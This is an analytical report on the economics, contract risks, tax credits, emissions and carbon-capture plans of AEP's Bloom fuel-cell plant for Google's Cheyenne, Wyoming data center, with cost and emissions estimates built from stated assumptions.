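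If Google had to pay only for the power it used, the owners would be about $2.7 billion short after recovering $0.4 billion from resale. AEP's 92% share of that loss would be about $2.5 billion, or some 70% of the operating earnings it expects for 2026. The full $3.1 billion is less than six days of Alphabet's capital spending at the recent rate. The loss would hurt AEP far more than it would hurt Google, so it would be odd if AEP had agreed to carry it without a minimum payment or an exit fee. AEP's other recent deals also suggest that it has such protection. Under a planned nuclear project in Indiana, Amazon's contract would cover the cost of the plant and its operation, according to *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy* (Walton, 2026).

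Bloom has the least to lose from an early closure, since it will have received the $2.65 billion years before. If modules last five years, closing the plant after year eight would cancel the replacements due around years 10 and 15, or 21,600 modules in all. Bloom would lose those sales if its service terms require AEP to buy each replacement. But if Bloom has promised to keep the plant working for a fixed fee, and the modules wear out faster than it expected, closing early could save it money.

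The option to move the cells to another site may not help Google in 2036. Fehrman described it as applying if the Cheyenne site does not advance, meaning if the project does not get started there. A right to move a working plant would be a more generous term.

### Google's pledge and Wyoming's other customers

Google announced on 5 November that it would pay for all the power used at the Wyoming data center. Ehsan notes that the pledge applies to this site only. The timing was useful, since Gina Hinojosa had, by Ehsan's account, won the governorship of Texas two days earlier after campaigning for a moratorium on new data centers.

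Google has promised to pay for all the power it uses and for the infrastructure the project requires. The second promise matters more to other customers. Any customer has to pay for the power it uses, but if Google uses less than planned, somebody must still pay for the plants and lines built to supply it. The pledge protects residents well if it covers infrastructure that Google later abandons. But a public pledge is weaker than a contract, so residents depend on the agreements with Black Hills and on the Wyoming Public Service Commission, which sets the prices of Black Hills' utility in Cheyenne.

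AEP's plant poses little direct risk to utility customers, since AEP has none in Wyoming to charge for a loss. A loss could indirectly affect AEP's customers in other states if it damaged AEP's credit rating and raised borrowing costs for the whole group. But the plant is only about 4% of AEP's new five-year plan, and state commissions can bar a utility from charging customers for such costs.

Wyoming has no retail competition in electricity, so a data center in Black Hills' territory normally buys its power through Black Hills. The company worked with Microsoft to develop a tariff for large customers, which the commission approved in 2016. The tariff separates these customers' supply from everyone else's. The utility obtains electricity for the data center on the market or from particular plants and charges the data center for it. The tariff's 115% capacity requirement also keeps large customers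 from relying on power plants that residents are paying for.

Williams expects that regulators may examine how costs are divided between new corporate customers and existing ones, especially if the project needs backup from the grid or leaves behind plants that no longer earn back their cost. If Google left in year eight, the gas-fired generation that Black Hills is adding for the campus would leave the utility with far more capacity than Cheyenne needs. Black Hills could sell the power elsewhere, collect an exit fee from Google or ask the commission to let it charge other customers. The reports on the agreements do not give the exit terms, and a gap in those terms would be a greater risk to residents than anything in AEP's contract.

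Black Hills may also be an intermediary between AEP and Google, reselling the fuel cells' output as Tallgrass's July filing describes. In that case, AEP might have a claim against Black Hills if Google stopped paying. A careful utility would insist on a clause that could prevent this by making its payments to AEP depend on Google's payments to it. Neither AEP nor Black Hills has disclosed whether such a clause exists.

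Another common complaint about gas-powered data centers is that they raise the price of gas for everyone, including households that heat with it. A payment pledge doesn't cover this increase, because it appears on other people's bills. This plant alone would have a tiny effect on the price, since it would burn about 0.1% of the gas the United States produces. The complaint is stronger when applied to all the new data centers together, but no single company's pledge could resolve it.

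Black Hills replies that service to data centers pays for itself. AEP argues that large customers also make power cheaper for others by taking on part of the grid's fixed costs. It projects savings of up to $16 billion for residential customers in its own territories over the life of the contracts, according to Statementdog's transcript. This works if the new customer pays more than it costs to serve and stays long enough to pay off whatever the utility built for it. AEP relies on take-or-pay agreements to ensure this, which tends to support the critics' focus on exit terms.

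### The Ohio contracts

AEP's fuel-cell contracts in Ohio raised the question of who pays more publicly, because AEP's regulated utility signed them and had to promise that other customers would not bear the costs. Amazon's plant in Hilliard accounts for about three-quarters of the contracts' 98 MW, and Cologix has the rest. Martin reports that Amazon is to cover the costs of its project, including equipment and pipeline upgrades.

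The state utilities commission accepted the promise to protect other customers. That promise doesn't resolve the objections in the later appeal that the approval was anti-competitive and discriminatory.

The competition argument is that AEP's utility had an unfair advantage over rival suppliers. Ohioans can choose who generates their electricity, but a monopoly delivers it. In 2023 the utility stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio because its network there was full, and it then offered fuel cells to customers who could not wait. A rival generating company could have offered them too, but it would not have had the utility's knowledge of who was waiting, and those customers would not have needed it for a grid connection later. The discrimination complaint is that two customers get special terms that others on the same network do not. AEP's best reply is that both customers needed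 power the grid could not yet deliver and agreed to pay for it themselves, so nobody else was worse off. This answers households' concerns well but does little to answer a competing supplier's.

A court can dismiss an appeal on procedural grounds or because the party that filed it withdraws it, so the June 2026 dismissal of the appeals doesn't by itself show that the judges rejected these objections.

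The Wyoming structure protects AEP's ordinary customers better than a promise would, but it gives outsiders less to examine. In Ohio, opponents could study an application, object to it before a commission and take the commission to court. AEP didn't need a commission to approve its price in Wyoming, and the public knows the terms mostly from what AEP has chosen to tell investors.

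## What the electricity is likely to cost

Neither AEP nor Google has published a price for the electricity from the Cheyenne plant. AEP has released only equipment and construction costs, about $2.65 billion for Bloom's fuel cells and about $4 billion for the plant. Google's payments would have to cover the $4 billion plus a profit, and someone also has to pay for gas and replacement stacks for 20 years. The estimate below is $550–670 million a year, or $11–13 billion over the contract.

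That is an estimate of cost, and the price could differ. AEP negotiated with a customer in a hurry, so it may have obtained a higher return than I assumed here.

### What the $4 billion covers

Dividing the investment by the capacity gives the capital cost per kilowatt, the usual way to compare power plants:

$4 billion ÷ 702,000 kW = about $5,700 per kW

AEP owns 92% of the project company, so the $4 billion could be AEP's share or the cost of the whole plant. Williams and Howland say AEP plans to spend that amount, while ServerNews calls it the cost of the project. The figure probably covers the whole plant, because a company that controls a subsidiary normally reports all of the subsidiary's spending as its own. If it covers only AEP's share, the plant costs $4.35 billion, or about $6,200 per kW.

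It is unclear whether the figure includes carbon capture. AEP says the plant will have it, but Williams notes that the company has given no details of the technology or how much carbon dioxide it would capture. Subtracting the cost of the cells leaves $1.35 billion, or about $1,900 per kW. That seems like a lot for foundations, pipes and transformers, since Bloom's servers arrive as finished cabinets. The remainder might include some capture equipment, but it might equally include interest, since financing the cells at 8% would cost about $420 million if AEP pays for them two years before the plant opens. The estimates here assume no extra cost for capture, so they could be too low.

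AEP's $4 billion may be part of Google's $17 billion. Telecompaper describes the $17 billion as the value of the project with AEP, Black Hills, Tallgrass and Related Digital, so adding the two figures could count the fuel-cell plant twice.

### The price of the cells

AEP paid about $2.65 billion for "a substantial portion" of its 900 MW option, according to American Electric Power's *Form 8-K* (2026). The price per kilowatt depends on how large that portion was:

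| Cells bought | Price per kW | Cost of the 702 MW for Cheyenne | Left for the rest of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 702 MW | About $3,800 | $2.65 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 900 MW | About $2,900 | $2.07 billion | $1.93 billion |

One sentence in a Reuters report of 8 January supports the second row, because it states without qualification that AEP's unit exercised the 900 MW option. But the same report opens with the words "substantial portion", which people wouldn't normally use to mean all of something, and AEP repeated the phrase in its July quarterly report. The purchase was also for one plant, which AEP later announced at 702 MW. So $3,800 per kW is probably closer, although AEP could have bought some spare cells.

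### Working out a levelized cost

The levelized cost of electricity is the constant price per megawatt-hour that would just cover a plant's costs over its life and a return for its owners. It equals the present value of all the plant's costs divided by the present value of all the electricity it produces. The calculation uses present values because a dollar spent on construction in 2027 costs the owner more than a dollar spent on repairs in 2040.

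If costs and output are the same every year, the cost per unit of electricity is one year's costs divided by one year's output. The Cheyenne example has three parts.

**Capital.** The mortgage calculation for the $4 billion, at 8% over 20 years, gave annual payments of $407 million. Spread over a year's output at a 90% capacity factor, that is:

$407 million ÷ 5.53 million MWh = $74 per MWh

**Gas.** At Bloom's lifetime average efficiency, a megawatt-hour takes about 7 million Btu of gas. Wyoming is a gas-producing state, and gas in the Rockies usually sells for a little less than the national benchmark. A delivered price of $4 per million Btu is an assumption, and it leads to:

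7 × $4 = $28 per MWh

AEP has not disclosed what it will pay for service and new stacks, but Bloom's accounts allow a rough estimate. In 2024 the company earned a little over $200 million from servicing about 1,300 MW of cells, or roughly $160 per kW a year. At a 90% capacity factor, each kilowatt of capacity generates 7.9 MWh a year, so service costs about $20 per MWh.

The total is $122 per MWh, or 12.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Capital makes up 60% of it, whereas in an ordinary gas plant that runs all year, fuel is often the largest cost.

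The service figure is the least certain of the three. Bloom lost money on service for years, so its past service revenue may understate the cost. In 2019, the short-seller Hindenburg estimated that Bloom faced $2.2 billion in undisclosed service costs, an accusation Bloom rejected. But technicians at Cheyenne would maintain 2,160 servers in one place, which should be cheaper than driving between hundreds of shops and offices.

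The calculation also leaves out income tax, property tax and insurance, and it holds gas and service prices flat for 20 years. All of these simplifications make the estimate too low.

### What would change the total

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| Base case | $122 |
| 6% return | $111 |
| 10% return | $133 |
| Gas at $2 per million Btu | $108 |
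| Gas at $6 | $136 |
| Gas at $8 | $150 |
| 95% capacity factor | $117 |
| 84% capacity factor | $128 |
| 60% capacity factor | $168 |
| Stacks last three years instead of five | $135 |

The stack row slightly overstates the effect because it scales the whole service cost in proportion to the number of replacements. If the return were 10%, the gas price were $6 and the capacity factor fell to 84%, the total would be about $154.

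The 60% row shows roughly what each megawatt-hour would cost in the early years if the campus fills up slowly and uses only part of the plant's output.

Normal wear has a smaller effect. The difference between Bloom's usual 95% guarantee and the 84% California median changes the cost by about $12 per MWh, less than a $2 change in the price of gas does.

### The federal tax credit

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a US tax law passed in July 2025, gives the owner of a new fuel-cell plant a tax credit worth 30% of the cost of qualifying equipment if construction begins after 31 December 2025. The credit falls under section 48E of the tax code, which otherwise covers only power plants with no greenhouse gas emissions. Congress exempted fuel cells from that requirement, so a plant that runs on natural gas qualifies even if it captures no carbon.

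A plant therefore meets the date test if construction starts in 2026, or if the start is delayed until 2027. For tax purposes, a developer can begin construction by starting significant physical work or by spending 5% of the project's cost, so the start date need not be the day someone breaks ground. Work in a supplier's factory can count if the supplier is making the equipment under a binding contract and not taking it from stock.

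AEP signed its purchase of the cells on 4 January 2026. To qualify, a project had to start on or after 1 January. Starting in December could have cost AEP as much as $1.2 billion, so the company had a good reason to wait, though the timing may be a coincidence.

If the credit applies to the whole $4 billion, it reduces the capital part of the levelized cost by 30%, from $74 to about $52 per MWh. The total falls from $122 to about $100. But power lines beyond the plant and carbon-capture equipment might not count as part of a fuel-cell system. If only the $2.65 billion of cells qualified, the credit would be worth $795 million and capital would cost about $59 per MWh, for a total of $107.

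AEP's disclosures about the plant don't mention the credit. But AEP includes "proceeds from the sale of tax credits" among its expected sources of capital in its list of risks to investors, which suggests it would sell this one if it had no use for it. Buyers usually pay slightly less than face value. AEP warned in July that it was still waiting for significant Treasury guidance on recent tax laws. Restrictions on parts from China and a few other countries may also complicate a claim, but the plant probably qualifies for most of the credit.

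The subsidy goes to the plant's owners. Google benefits only if the contract price is lower because of it, which seems likely, since both companies knew the rule when AEP signed the 20-year sale. Taxpayers would then pay up to $1.2 billion toward Google's electricity. Google's pledge to pay for all of its own power doesn't address that subsidy.

### Compared with turbines and solar

In June 2025 the investment bank Lazard, whose annual survey is the industry's usual reference, put the cost of unsubsidized power at $48–109 per MWh from new combined-cycle plants and $149–251 from simple-cycle turbines. Comparing Bloom's cells with the simple-cycle range makes them look misleadingly cheap, because that range is for "peakers" that run for perhaps a tenth of the year, so each megawatt-hour carries far more of the capital cost. A turbine running all year at a data center costs much less per megawatt-hour.

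A fairer comparison gives every plant the same 8% return, 20-year life and annual output, and the same $4 gas. The remaining inputs are:

- **Combined-cycle gas:** $2,500 per kW at sea level. In 2025 John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra, put the cost at about $2,400, three times what it had been a few years earlier. Thin air raises it to about $3,100 at Cheyenne. Efficiency is 60%.
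- **Simple-cycle gas:** $1,600 per kW at sea level and $2,000 at Cheyenne, with 40% efficiency. AEP's own plans support the first figure. Its utility SWEPCO expects to pay $723 million for a 450 MW gas plant and the conversion of two coal units, so the new plant can't cost more than about $1,600 per kW.
- **Solar with storage:** about 2,550 MW of panels at $1,400 per kW, and batteries at $250 per kilowatt-hour that can supply 632 MW for 16 hours. The investment is about $6.1 billion.

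| Plant | Capital | Fuel | Service | Total per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom fuel cells, no credit | $74 | $28 | $20 | $122 |
| Bloom fuel cells, full 30% credit | $52 | $28 | $20 | $100 |
| Combined-cycle gas | $40 | $25 | $5 | $70 |
| Simple-cycle gas | $26 | $38 | $8 | $72 |
| Solar with 16 hours of storage | $112 | – | $12 | $124 |

The fuel cells cost about $50 per MWh more than either kind of turbine if AEP gets no credit, and about $30 more if it does. These figures are illustrative, and the turbine figures especially depend on when a buyer ordered, but modest errors would not close the gap. The $50 premium used earlier to test the argument from speed was a deliberately high guess, but it is about right if AEP gets no credit.

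The fuel cells' greater efficiency doesn't make up the difference in cost. They use about 2.4 million Btu less gas per megawatt-hour than the simple-cycle turbine, which saves roughly $10 when gas is $4 per million Btu. Even with the full tax credit, gas would have to reach about $15 per million Btu for the two to cost the same, far above what US buyers normally pay.

The solar cost estimate is probably too low. AEP's regulated utilities have approval to buy 884 MW of wind, solar and batteries for about $2.3 billion, or $2,600 per kW, well above the price assumed here for panels. Sixteen hours of storage would power the data center overnight but not through a week of winter cloud, so it would still need backup. Under the 2025 law, a solar farm that starts construction after 4 July 2026 gets no tax credit unless it is running by the end of 2027, although batteries still qualify. With a 30%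 credit on the batteries alone, the solar plant's power would cost about $110 per MWh, more than power from the fuel cells with their own credit. Without any credits the two would cost about the same, so the law makes gas-fed fuel cells cheaper than round-the-clock solar at this site.

### Bloom's answer on grid and backup costs

Bloom answers the complaint that its cells are expensive by saying that customers should count what they no longer have to buy. A data center with its own reliable power plant may not need new transmission lines or backup diesel generators, and may not have to pay the utility's delivery charges.

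If diesel backup costs about $1,000 per kW, avoiding it saves $13 per MWh on the same 20-year terms. Avoiding a grid connection that costs as much would save another $13. Together, these savings would nearly cover the $30 premium that remains after the tax credit.

But turbines on the same site avoid the same transmission lines, so this argument favors fuel cells over a distant power station, not over the turbines that Tallgrass plans next door. Google also isn't avoiding much at Cheyenne, because it is still paying for up to 590 MW of grid service and the campus will have batteries and backup turbines.

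Bloom has a better argument about the cost of spare capacity. A site that depends on a few large turbines needs a whole extra machine in case one fails, while a fuel-cell plant loses one small module at a time. If a developer had to buy three turbines to be sure of having two running, the cost of simple-cycle power would rise from $72 to about $85 per MWh, and combined-cycle power from $70 to $90. Fuel-cell power at $100 would then be only a little more expensive.

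Holbrook and colleagues' estimate that a power plant for a gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion supports the same conclusion. That is $5,000 per kW of computing, double the price of a single combined-cycle plant at sea level and not far below AEP's $5,700 per kW. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because AEP's plant is part of a larger system, while the plant in Holbrook's estimate is meant to serve a data center alone. On a campus of this size, the fuel cells, turbines and grid connection can also back each other up, so each needs less spare capacity.

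The fuel cells therefore still look more expensive than the rest of Google's supply, by perhaps $10–30 per MWh if AEP receives the full credit. At the plant's expected output, the difference is about $55–165 million a year. Google could recover that if the cells let it open even part of the campus months earlier.

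## Emissions, carbon capture and whether the power is low-carbon

Bloom's cells release carbon dioxide when they run on natural gas. AEP plans to capture it at Cheyenne, but the cells can run without capture equipment. People who call fuel cells clean may mean any of four things, and the table shows which are true without capture.

| Claim | Without carbon capture |
|---|---|
| The cells make electricity without combustion | Nearly true, though the system burns leftover fuel |
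| They cause little local air pollution | True |
| They release less carbon dioxide than the power they displace | Depends on what that power is |
| They release almost no carbon dioxide | False |

### Combustion and local air pollution

A cell oxidizes most of its fuel electrochemically, and the system burns the rest to stay hot. The New Mexico Environment Department classes Bloom's servers as "stationary combustion equipment" under its smoke rule, because the legal definition covers any device that oxidizes fuel. The department's *Statement of Basis* (2026) includes this classification in its explanation of the draft permit for the 2,462 MW Bloom plant near Santa Teresa.

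Without a large flame, Bloom's fuel cells produce less air pollution. Nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, arise mostly when nitrogen and oxygen from the air react above about 1,500°C. Bloom's cells work at 700–900°C, which is too cool for most of that reaction. The filter that protects the cells' nickel from sulfur also leaves very little sulfur dioxide in the exhaust.

Wyoming's air permit allows up to 900 MW of fuel cells at Cheyenne. Most of them will be the same model as in New Mexico, so the limits in the New Mexico Air Quality Bureau's draft are a reasonable guide to the pollution. The last column scales those limits to 5.53 million MWh a year, the output of 702 MW at a 90% capacity factor.

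| Pollutant | New Mexico limit (US tons a year) | Scaled to Cheyenne |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 37.2 | 9.5 |
| Carbon monoxide | 161.2 | 41 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 124.0 | 32 |
| Fine particles | 75.4 | 19 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

A combined-cycle plant with good exhaust controls would release roughly 130 tons of nitrogen oxides to make the same electricity. These limits support Bloom Energy's 2024 claim that its cells virtually eliminate nitrogen and sulfur oxides. The limits are estimates for a plant that has yet to run, and opponents in New Mexico object that they are based on three short tests of a single 65 kW module. But actual nitrogen oxide emissions could be ten times higher and still be below the combined-cycle plant's.

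This advantage matters more at Cheyenne than at most sites because permit modeling showed that Tallgrass's turbines would bring local air pollution close to federal limits. According to measuredai, the modeling put nitrogen dioxide at 99.7% of the one-hour standard and fine particles at 96% of the annual one. Another 700 MW of turbines might have pushed pollution over the limit. Local air quality is a better environmental reason than climate for choosing fuel cells here, at least until carbon capture works.

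### Carbon dioxide without capture

Every carbon atom that enters the plant as methane has to leave it, nearly always as carbon dioxide, whether or not there is a flame. Emissions therefore depend on how much gas the plant uses. Natural gas produces 0.202 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh of energy it contains. At Bloom's lifetime average efficiency of 54%, the calculation is:

0.202 ÷ 0.54 = 0.374 tonnes per MWh of electricity

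5.53 million MWh × 0.374 = 2.07 million tonnes a year

That is about what 450,000 typical American cars emit. The rate would be about 0.34 tonnes per MWh with new cells at 60% efficiency, and 0.40 if efficiency fell to 50%.

The New Mexico draft permit gives almost the same result. It lists 8.82 million US tons of greenhouse gases for 21.57 million MWh, or 0.371 tonnes per MWh. The match is partly luck, because the permit's gas limit works out to only about 0.35 tonnes per MWh, and the applicant seems to have added a margin.

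| Source of electricity | Tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh |
|---|---|
| Coal plant | About 1.0 |
| Simple-cycle gas turbine, 40% efficient | 0.51 |
| Bloom fuel cells, 54% efficient | 0.37 |
| Average US grid power | About 0.35 |
| New combined-cycle gas plant, 60% efficient | 0.34 |

Without capture, then, the plant's electricity would be about as carbon-intensive as average American grid power.

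When Bloom announced its supply agreement with AEP, it claimed that the cells would emit 34% less carbon dioxide than the power plants they displaced on PJM, the grid that serves Ohio and much of the eastern United States. It compared the cells with marginal plants, which adjust their output as demand changes. If the cells emit 0.374 tonnes per MWh, the claim implies that those plants emit about 0.57, which is plausible for a mix of coal and older gas plants.

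The comparison doesn't apply in Wyoming because Google's campus is new demand, so the fuel cells there will add emissions without displacing existing power. The useful comparison is with the power Google would have bought instead. The fuel cells would emit 26% less than small simple-cycle turbines and 11% more than a new combined-cycle plant.

### Methane that escapes before it reaches the plant

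Wells, processing plants and pipelines leak some of the natural gas they handle, which is mostly methane. A tonne of fossil methane warms the climate about 83 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, and about 30 times as much over 100 years. The ratio is lower over the longer period because methane breaks down within decades.

At 54% efficiency, the plant needs about 133 kg of methane to make a megawatt-hour. If another 2% leaks on the way:

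133 kg × 0.02 = 2.7 kg of leaked methane per MWh

2.7 kg × 30 = about 80 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent over 100 years

2.7 kg × 83 = about 220 kg over 20 years

Leakage therefore adds about a fifth to the plant's climate effect on the longer timescale and more than half on the shorter one.

The 2% leak rate is an assumption that falls between two estimates for the US oil and gas industry. Alvarez and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2018 that the industry leaked 2.3% of the gas it produced, compared with about 1.4% in the government's inventory. Rates differ widely between gas fields, and none of the companies has said which fields will supply Cheyenne or how much they leak.

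Very little of the leakage would happen at the plant. One version of the New Mexico conditions would allow 950 purges a year of the tanks that remove sulfur, each holding 1,370 cubic feet of gas. The purged gas would total about 0.001% of the fuel. Better equipment at Cheyenne would therefore barely reduce methane leakage, but Google could require its gas suppliers to measure and repair leaks.

### How capture would work

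Carbon capture and storage means separating carbon dioxide from exhaust and injecting it deep underground. At an ordinary gas plant, separation is the expensive part. Turbine exhaust is mostly nitrogen from the air and only about 4% carbon dioxide, so the operator has to pass all the exhaust through a solvent that binds the carbon dioxide, then heat the solvent to release it.

A solid oxide fuel cell keeps the carbon dioxide it produces separate from the nitrogen in air, because only oxygen crosses its ceramic layer. The fuel side's exhaust is mostly steam and carbon dioxide, with some unused hydrogen and carbon monoxide.

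Many fuel-cell systems lose this advantage straight away. They burn the leftover fuel in the spent air from the other side of the cell, which mixes the nitrogen back in. There is a lot of this air, since it also cools the stack, and the carbon dioxide ends up about as dilute as in turbine exhaust. A plant designed for capture has to keep the two streams apart and then take these steps:

1. **Deal with the leftover fuel.** If the cells use 85% of their fuel, the dried exhaust is still only about 60% carbon dioxide. The operator can burn the rest in pure oxygen, or separate the hydrogen and send it back to the cells.
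2. **Remove the water.** Cooling condenses the steam, and a dryer takes out the remainder. Wet carbon dioxide forms an acid that corrodes steel pipes.
3. **Compress the gas.** Above about 74 times atmospheric pressure, carbon dioxide becomes dense enough to pump almost like a liquid. Compression takes roughly 0.1 MWh per tonne, or about 3% of the plant's output.
4. **Transport and inject it.** A pipeline carries the carbon dioxide to wells, which inject it into porous rock under a layer that gas can't easily pass through. The operator then monitors the site for leaks.

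The *Statement of Basis* describes the New Mexico plant's fuel-side exhaust as about 95% carbon dioxide once dried. That figure presumably applies after most of the leftover fuel is gone. The plant would release this gas to the atmosphere.

Fuel cells also release their exhaust through many stacks, a disadvantage for carbon capture that their advocates rarely mention. The New Mexico plant would have 2,275 stacks, while a turbine has one large one. At the same ratio, Cheyenne would have about 650, and AEP would need a network of pipes to gather the exhaust without letting air in or disturbing the pressure inside the cells.

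Nearly all the carbon dioxide could in principle go underground, but the annual capture rate also depends on how often the capture equipment works. If a system captures 98% while running but is off for a tenth of the year while the fuel cells keep running, it captures about 88% over the year.

### Experience with capture

Engineering studies for the US Department of Energy have modeled solid oxide fuel-cell plants that capture well over 90% of their carbon dioxide. In February 2025, Bloom and Chart Industries, which makes gas-processing equipment, announced a partnership to capture carbon dioxide from Bloom's cells. But no solid oxide installation of even tens of megawatts has a published record of capturing and storing its emissions for a year.

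The closest experience with carbon capture comes from other kinds of power plant. From 1991 to 2005, a gas-fired power station in Bellingham, Massachusetts, captured carbon dioxide from part of its exhaust, equivalent to about 40 MW of generation. Petra Nova, a project at a Texas coal plant, has captured about 90% of the carbon dioxide in the part of the exhaust it treats, and can capture 1.4 million tonnes a year. Boundary Dam, a Canadian coal unit, was designed to capture 90% but has averaged much less.

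At a 90% capture rate, Cheyenne would capture about 1.86 million tonnes of CO2 a year, more than Petra Nova can. AEP would use a simpler separation process than those projects did, but nobody has connected the equipment at this size.

Google has also agreed to buy most of the power from Broadwing Energy, a planned gas plant with carbon capture in Decatur, Illinois. Google's *Our first carbon capture and storage project* gives a capture rate of about 90%. According to the Associated Press' *Google touts fossil fuel-powered data center with almost no emissions* (2025), the plant will have a capacity of 400 MW, and its carbon dioxide will go into the Mount Simon aquifer, a deep saltwater formation.

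Udinmwen's article on the Wyoming announcement opens with the statement that Google "pushes carbon capture to 1GW". That figure may be the combined capacity of Broadwing and the Cheyenne fuel cells, about 1.1 GW, but neither plant has captured any carbon yet.

### What the companies have promised at Cheyenne

Carbon capture has been part of the campus's publicity from the start. Jean (2025), in *Cheyenne To Get Massive AI Data Center Powered By Gas*, reported that Tallgrass and Crusoe would use Wyoming gas "along with carbon capture technology". Later descriptions were more cautious. Cleanview listed storage among potential future plans. Mitsubishi Power said in May 2026 that being near Tallgrass's storage project "uniquely positions" the power plant for further decarbonization, but that statement doesn't commit anyone to using the storage.

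AEP went further in October, saying the fuel-cell plant would include carbon capture and aim for near-zero carbon emissions over its life cycle. According to Williams, AEP calls that result a planned objective. Google promised in November to capture carbon dioxide emissions, according to Bleizeffer. In a post for Google, Walter advertises "innovative carbon capture", and Telecompaper mentioned a capture system in its headline.

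Captured carbon dioxide would most likely go to Tallgrass's Trailblazer system, which carries it by pipeline to storage wells in eastern Laramie County, the same county as the campus. This route is given in *Project Tembo*, an entry in a database of capture projects. The entry also puts the carbon dioxide concentration in the cells' exhaust at about 12 times that of ordinary flue gas, which is reasonable if the exhaust is partly dried. But the entry is a poor source, because it still contains an instruction to write a project description and lists AEP as the buyer of the electricity when AEP is the seller.

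Public filings don't yet connect the campus to Trailblazer. In an exchange with a reader, measuredai described permit files for six injection wells designed to take 5.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The files list power plants in general among the sources, but both emitters connected at the time were in Nebraska, and measuredai had seen no filing for a pipeline from the campus. The reader, who runs a ranch opposite Tallgrass's compressor station, replied that contractors and employees had said the data center's carbon dioxide was part of the plan. This account is secondhand, but it fits the companies' later announcements.

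The wells could take Cheyenne's 1.86 million tonnes, 36% of their planned annual capacity, if other customers don't fill them first. Tallgrass is adding CO2 sources elsewhere. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Fairmont Compressor Station* gives notice of a permit for a new Tallgrass capture facility in that state.

| Part of the plan | What is public | What remains undisclosed |
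|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | AEP's aim of near-zero life-cycle emissions | Any percentage, and whether it covers downtime |
| Start date | Full operation of the cells by the end of 2028 | When capture begins |
| Equipment | The cells are Bloom's | The capture process, its supplier and its cost |
| Transport | Trailblazer is nearby | A route and permits for a connecting pipeline |
| Storage | Six wells designed for 5.1 million tonnes a year | A contract to store Cheyenne's carbon dioxide |
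| Enforcement | Google and AEP have announced capture publicly | What either owes if the plant runs without it |

The last row matters most because AEP can meet its 2028 target for operating the cells without storing any carbon dioxide, unless its contract with Google requires storage.

### The federal storage credit

Section 45Q of the US tax code provides a credit of $85 per tonne of stored carbon dioxide for projects that meet federal wage and apprenticeship rules. The credit rises with inflation from 2027 and lasts 12 years from the date the capture equipment enters service. To qualify, equipment at a power plant must be designed to capture at least 75% of the generating unit's emissions.

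At 90% capture, the Cheyenne plant could earn:

1.86 million tonnes × $85 = $158 million a year, or $29 per MWh

Neither AEP nor Google has announced that anyone will claim the credit. It normally goes to the owner of the capture equipment, which could be AEP's project company, Tallgrass or another investor.

The tax-credit deadlines give the owners more reason to hurry with the fuel cells than with carbon capture, so they might sensibly finish the cells first and add capture years later. measuredai quotes a requirement that the cells be "installed and ready to go by the end of 2028" to earn the 30% investment credit. For the separate storage credit, construction of the capture equipment only has to begin before 2033.

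The two credits may also conflict. Under the tax code, a facility can't receive the investment credit if a storage credit is allowed for it in the same year or an earlier one. The owners might avoid this by adding capture after claiming the investment credit, but that would give them another reason to delay capture. If they had to choose one credit, the decision would be close. Twelve years of storage credits are worth about $1.2 billion at an 8% discount rate, before subtracting the cost of capturing the carbon dioxide. The investment credit is worth about the same if all $4 billion of spending qualifies.

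If capture began at the same time as Google's 20-year supply, the storage credit would run out eight years before the contract did. Someone would then have to pay for compression and storage without the credit, or capture would stop. Starting capture later would shorten the gap.

### What 90% capture would leave

Capture at the plant does not remove the methane that leaks upstream. The table gives emissions in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh, without accounting for the plant power that the capture equipment would use. Including that power use would raise the figures with capture by a few percent.

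| Capture rate and gas leakage | Carbon dioxide from the plant | Total over 100 years | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capture, 2% leakage | 374 | 454 | 594 |
| 90% capture, 2% leakage | 37 | 117 | 257 |
| 98% capture, 2% leakage | 7 | 87 | 227 |
| 90% capture, 0.5% leakage | 37 | 57 | 92 |

With 2% methane leakage, capturing 90% of the plant's carbon dioxide would cut its total climate effect by 74% over 100 years and 57% over 20. On the 100-year basis, annual emissions would fall from 2.5 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to about 650,000. The plant would still be hard to call near-zero over its life cycle, because wind and nuclear power are usually put at around 12 kg per MWh, about a tenth of the plant's rate with capture.

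Once capture reaches 90%, reducing leaks lowers emissions more than capturing the remaining CO2. Reducing leakage from 2% to 0.5% would cut emissions by 60 kg per MWh, while raising the capture rate to 98% would cut them by 30 kg. AEP could come close to its stated aim only by doing both.

AEP's announcement covers only the fuel cells, which would supply about 35% of the campus's electricity at full load. If combined-cycle turbines supplied the rest, the campus would average 0.35 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh without capture and 0.23 with 90% capture at the fuel cells. The turbines' potential emissions are 10.4 million US tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to their permit application, more than four times what the fuel cells would emit. Actual emissions should be much lower than this legal maximum, but the data center could still release millions of tonnes a year even with carbon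 capture at the fuel cells.

Google's promise could also cover the turbines. Capturing their emissions would require the more expensive solvent process, which the companies have not announced plans to install.

### Google's goal for 2030

In 2020 Google set a goal of running on carbon-free energy every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. Williams still called the goal a commitment in October 2026.

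An hourly carbon-free goal is stricter than the usual practice of annual matching, in which a company buys as much renewable electricity over a year as it uses. Under annual matching, a data center can run on gas all night if its owner buys extra solar power at noon, perhaps in another state. An hourly goal requires carbon-free supply on the same grid at night too. Google already matches its annual use, but by its own count only 66% of its electricity in 2024 was carbon-free when measured hour by hour.

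Google's published definition of carbon-free energy covers sources that emit no carbon dioxide directly. Google treats gas with carbon capture as a special case and assesses it project by project, so the Cheyenne fuel cells could count at least in part. In an hour when the campus drew 1,800 MW and the fuel cells supplied their expected average of 632 MW, counting 90% of their output as carbon-free would give Google 569 MW, or 32% of demand. Wind power from the public grid could add to that. If capture hadn't started, the fuel cells would contribute no carbon-free power.

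The campus is large enough to affect Google's overall progress toward its goal. At full load all year, it would use 15.8 million MWh, about half of what all Google's data centers used in 2024. It won't reach that size by 2030, and Google's consumption elsewhere is growing too. But the goal gets harder to reach each year that this mostly gas-powered site expands.

### Does the plant undermine the goal or advance capture?

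Both can be true, depending on when capture starts and how well it works.

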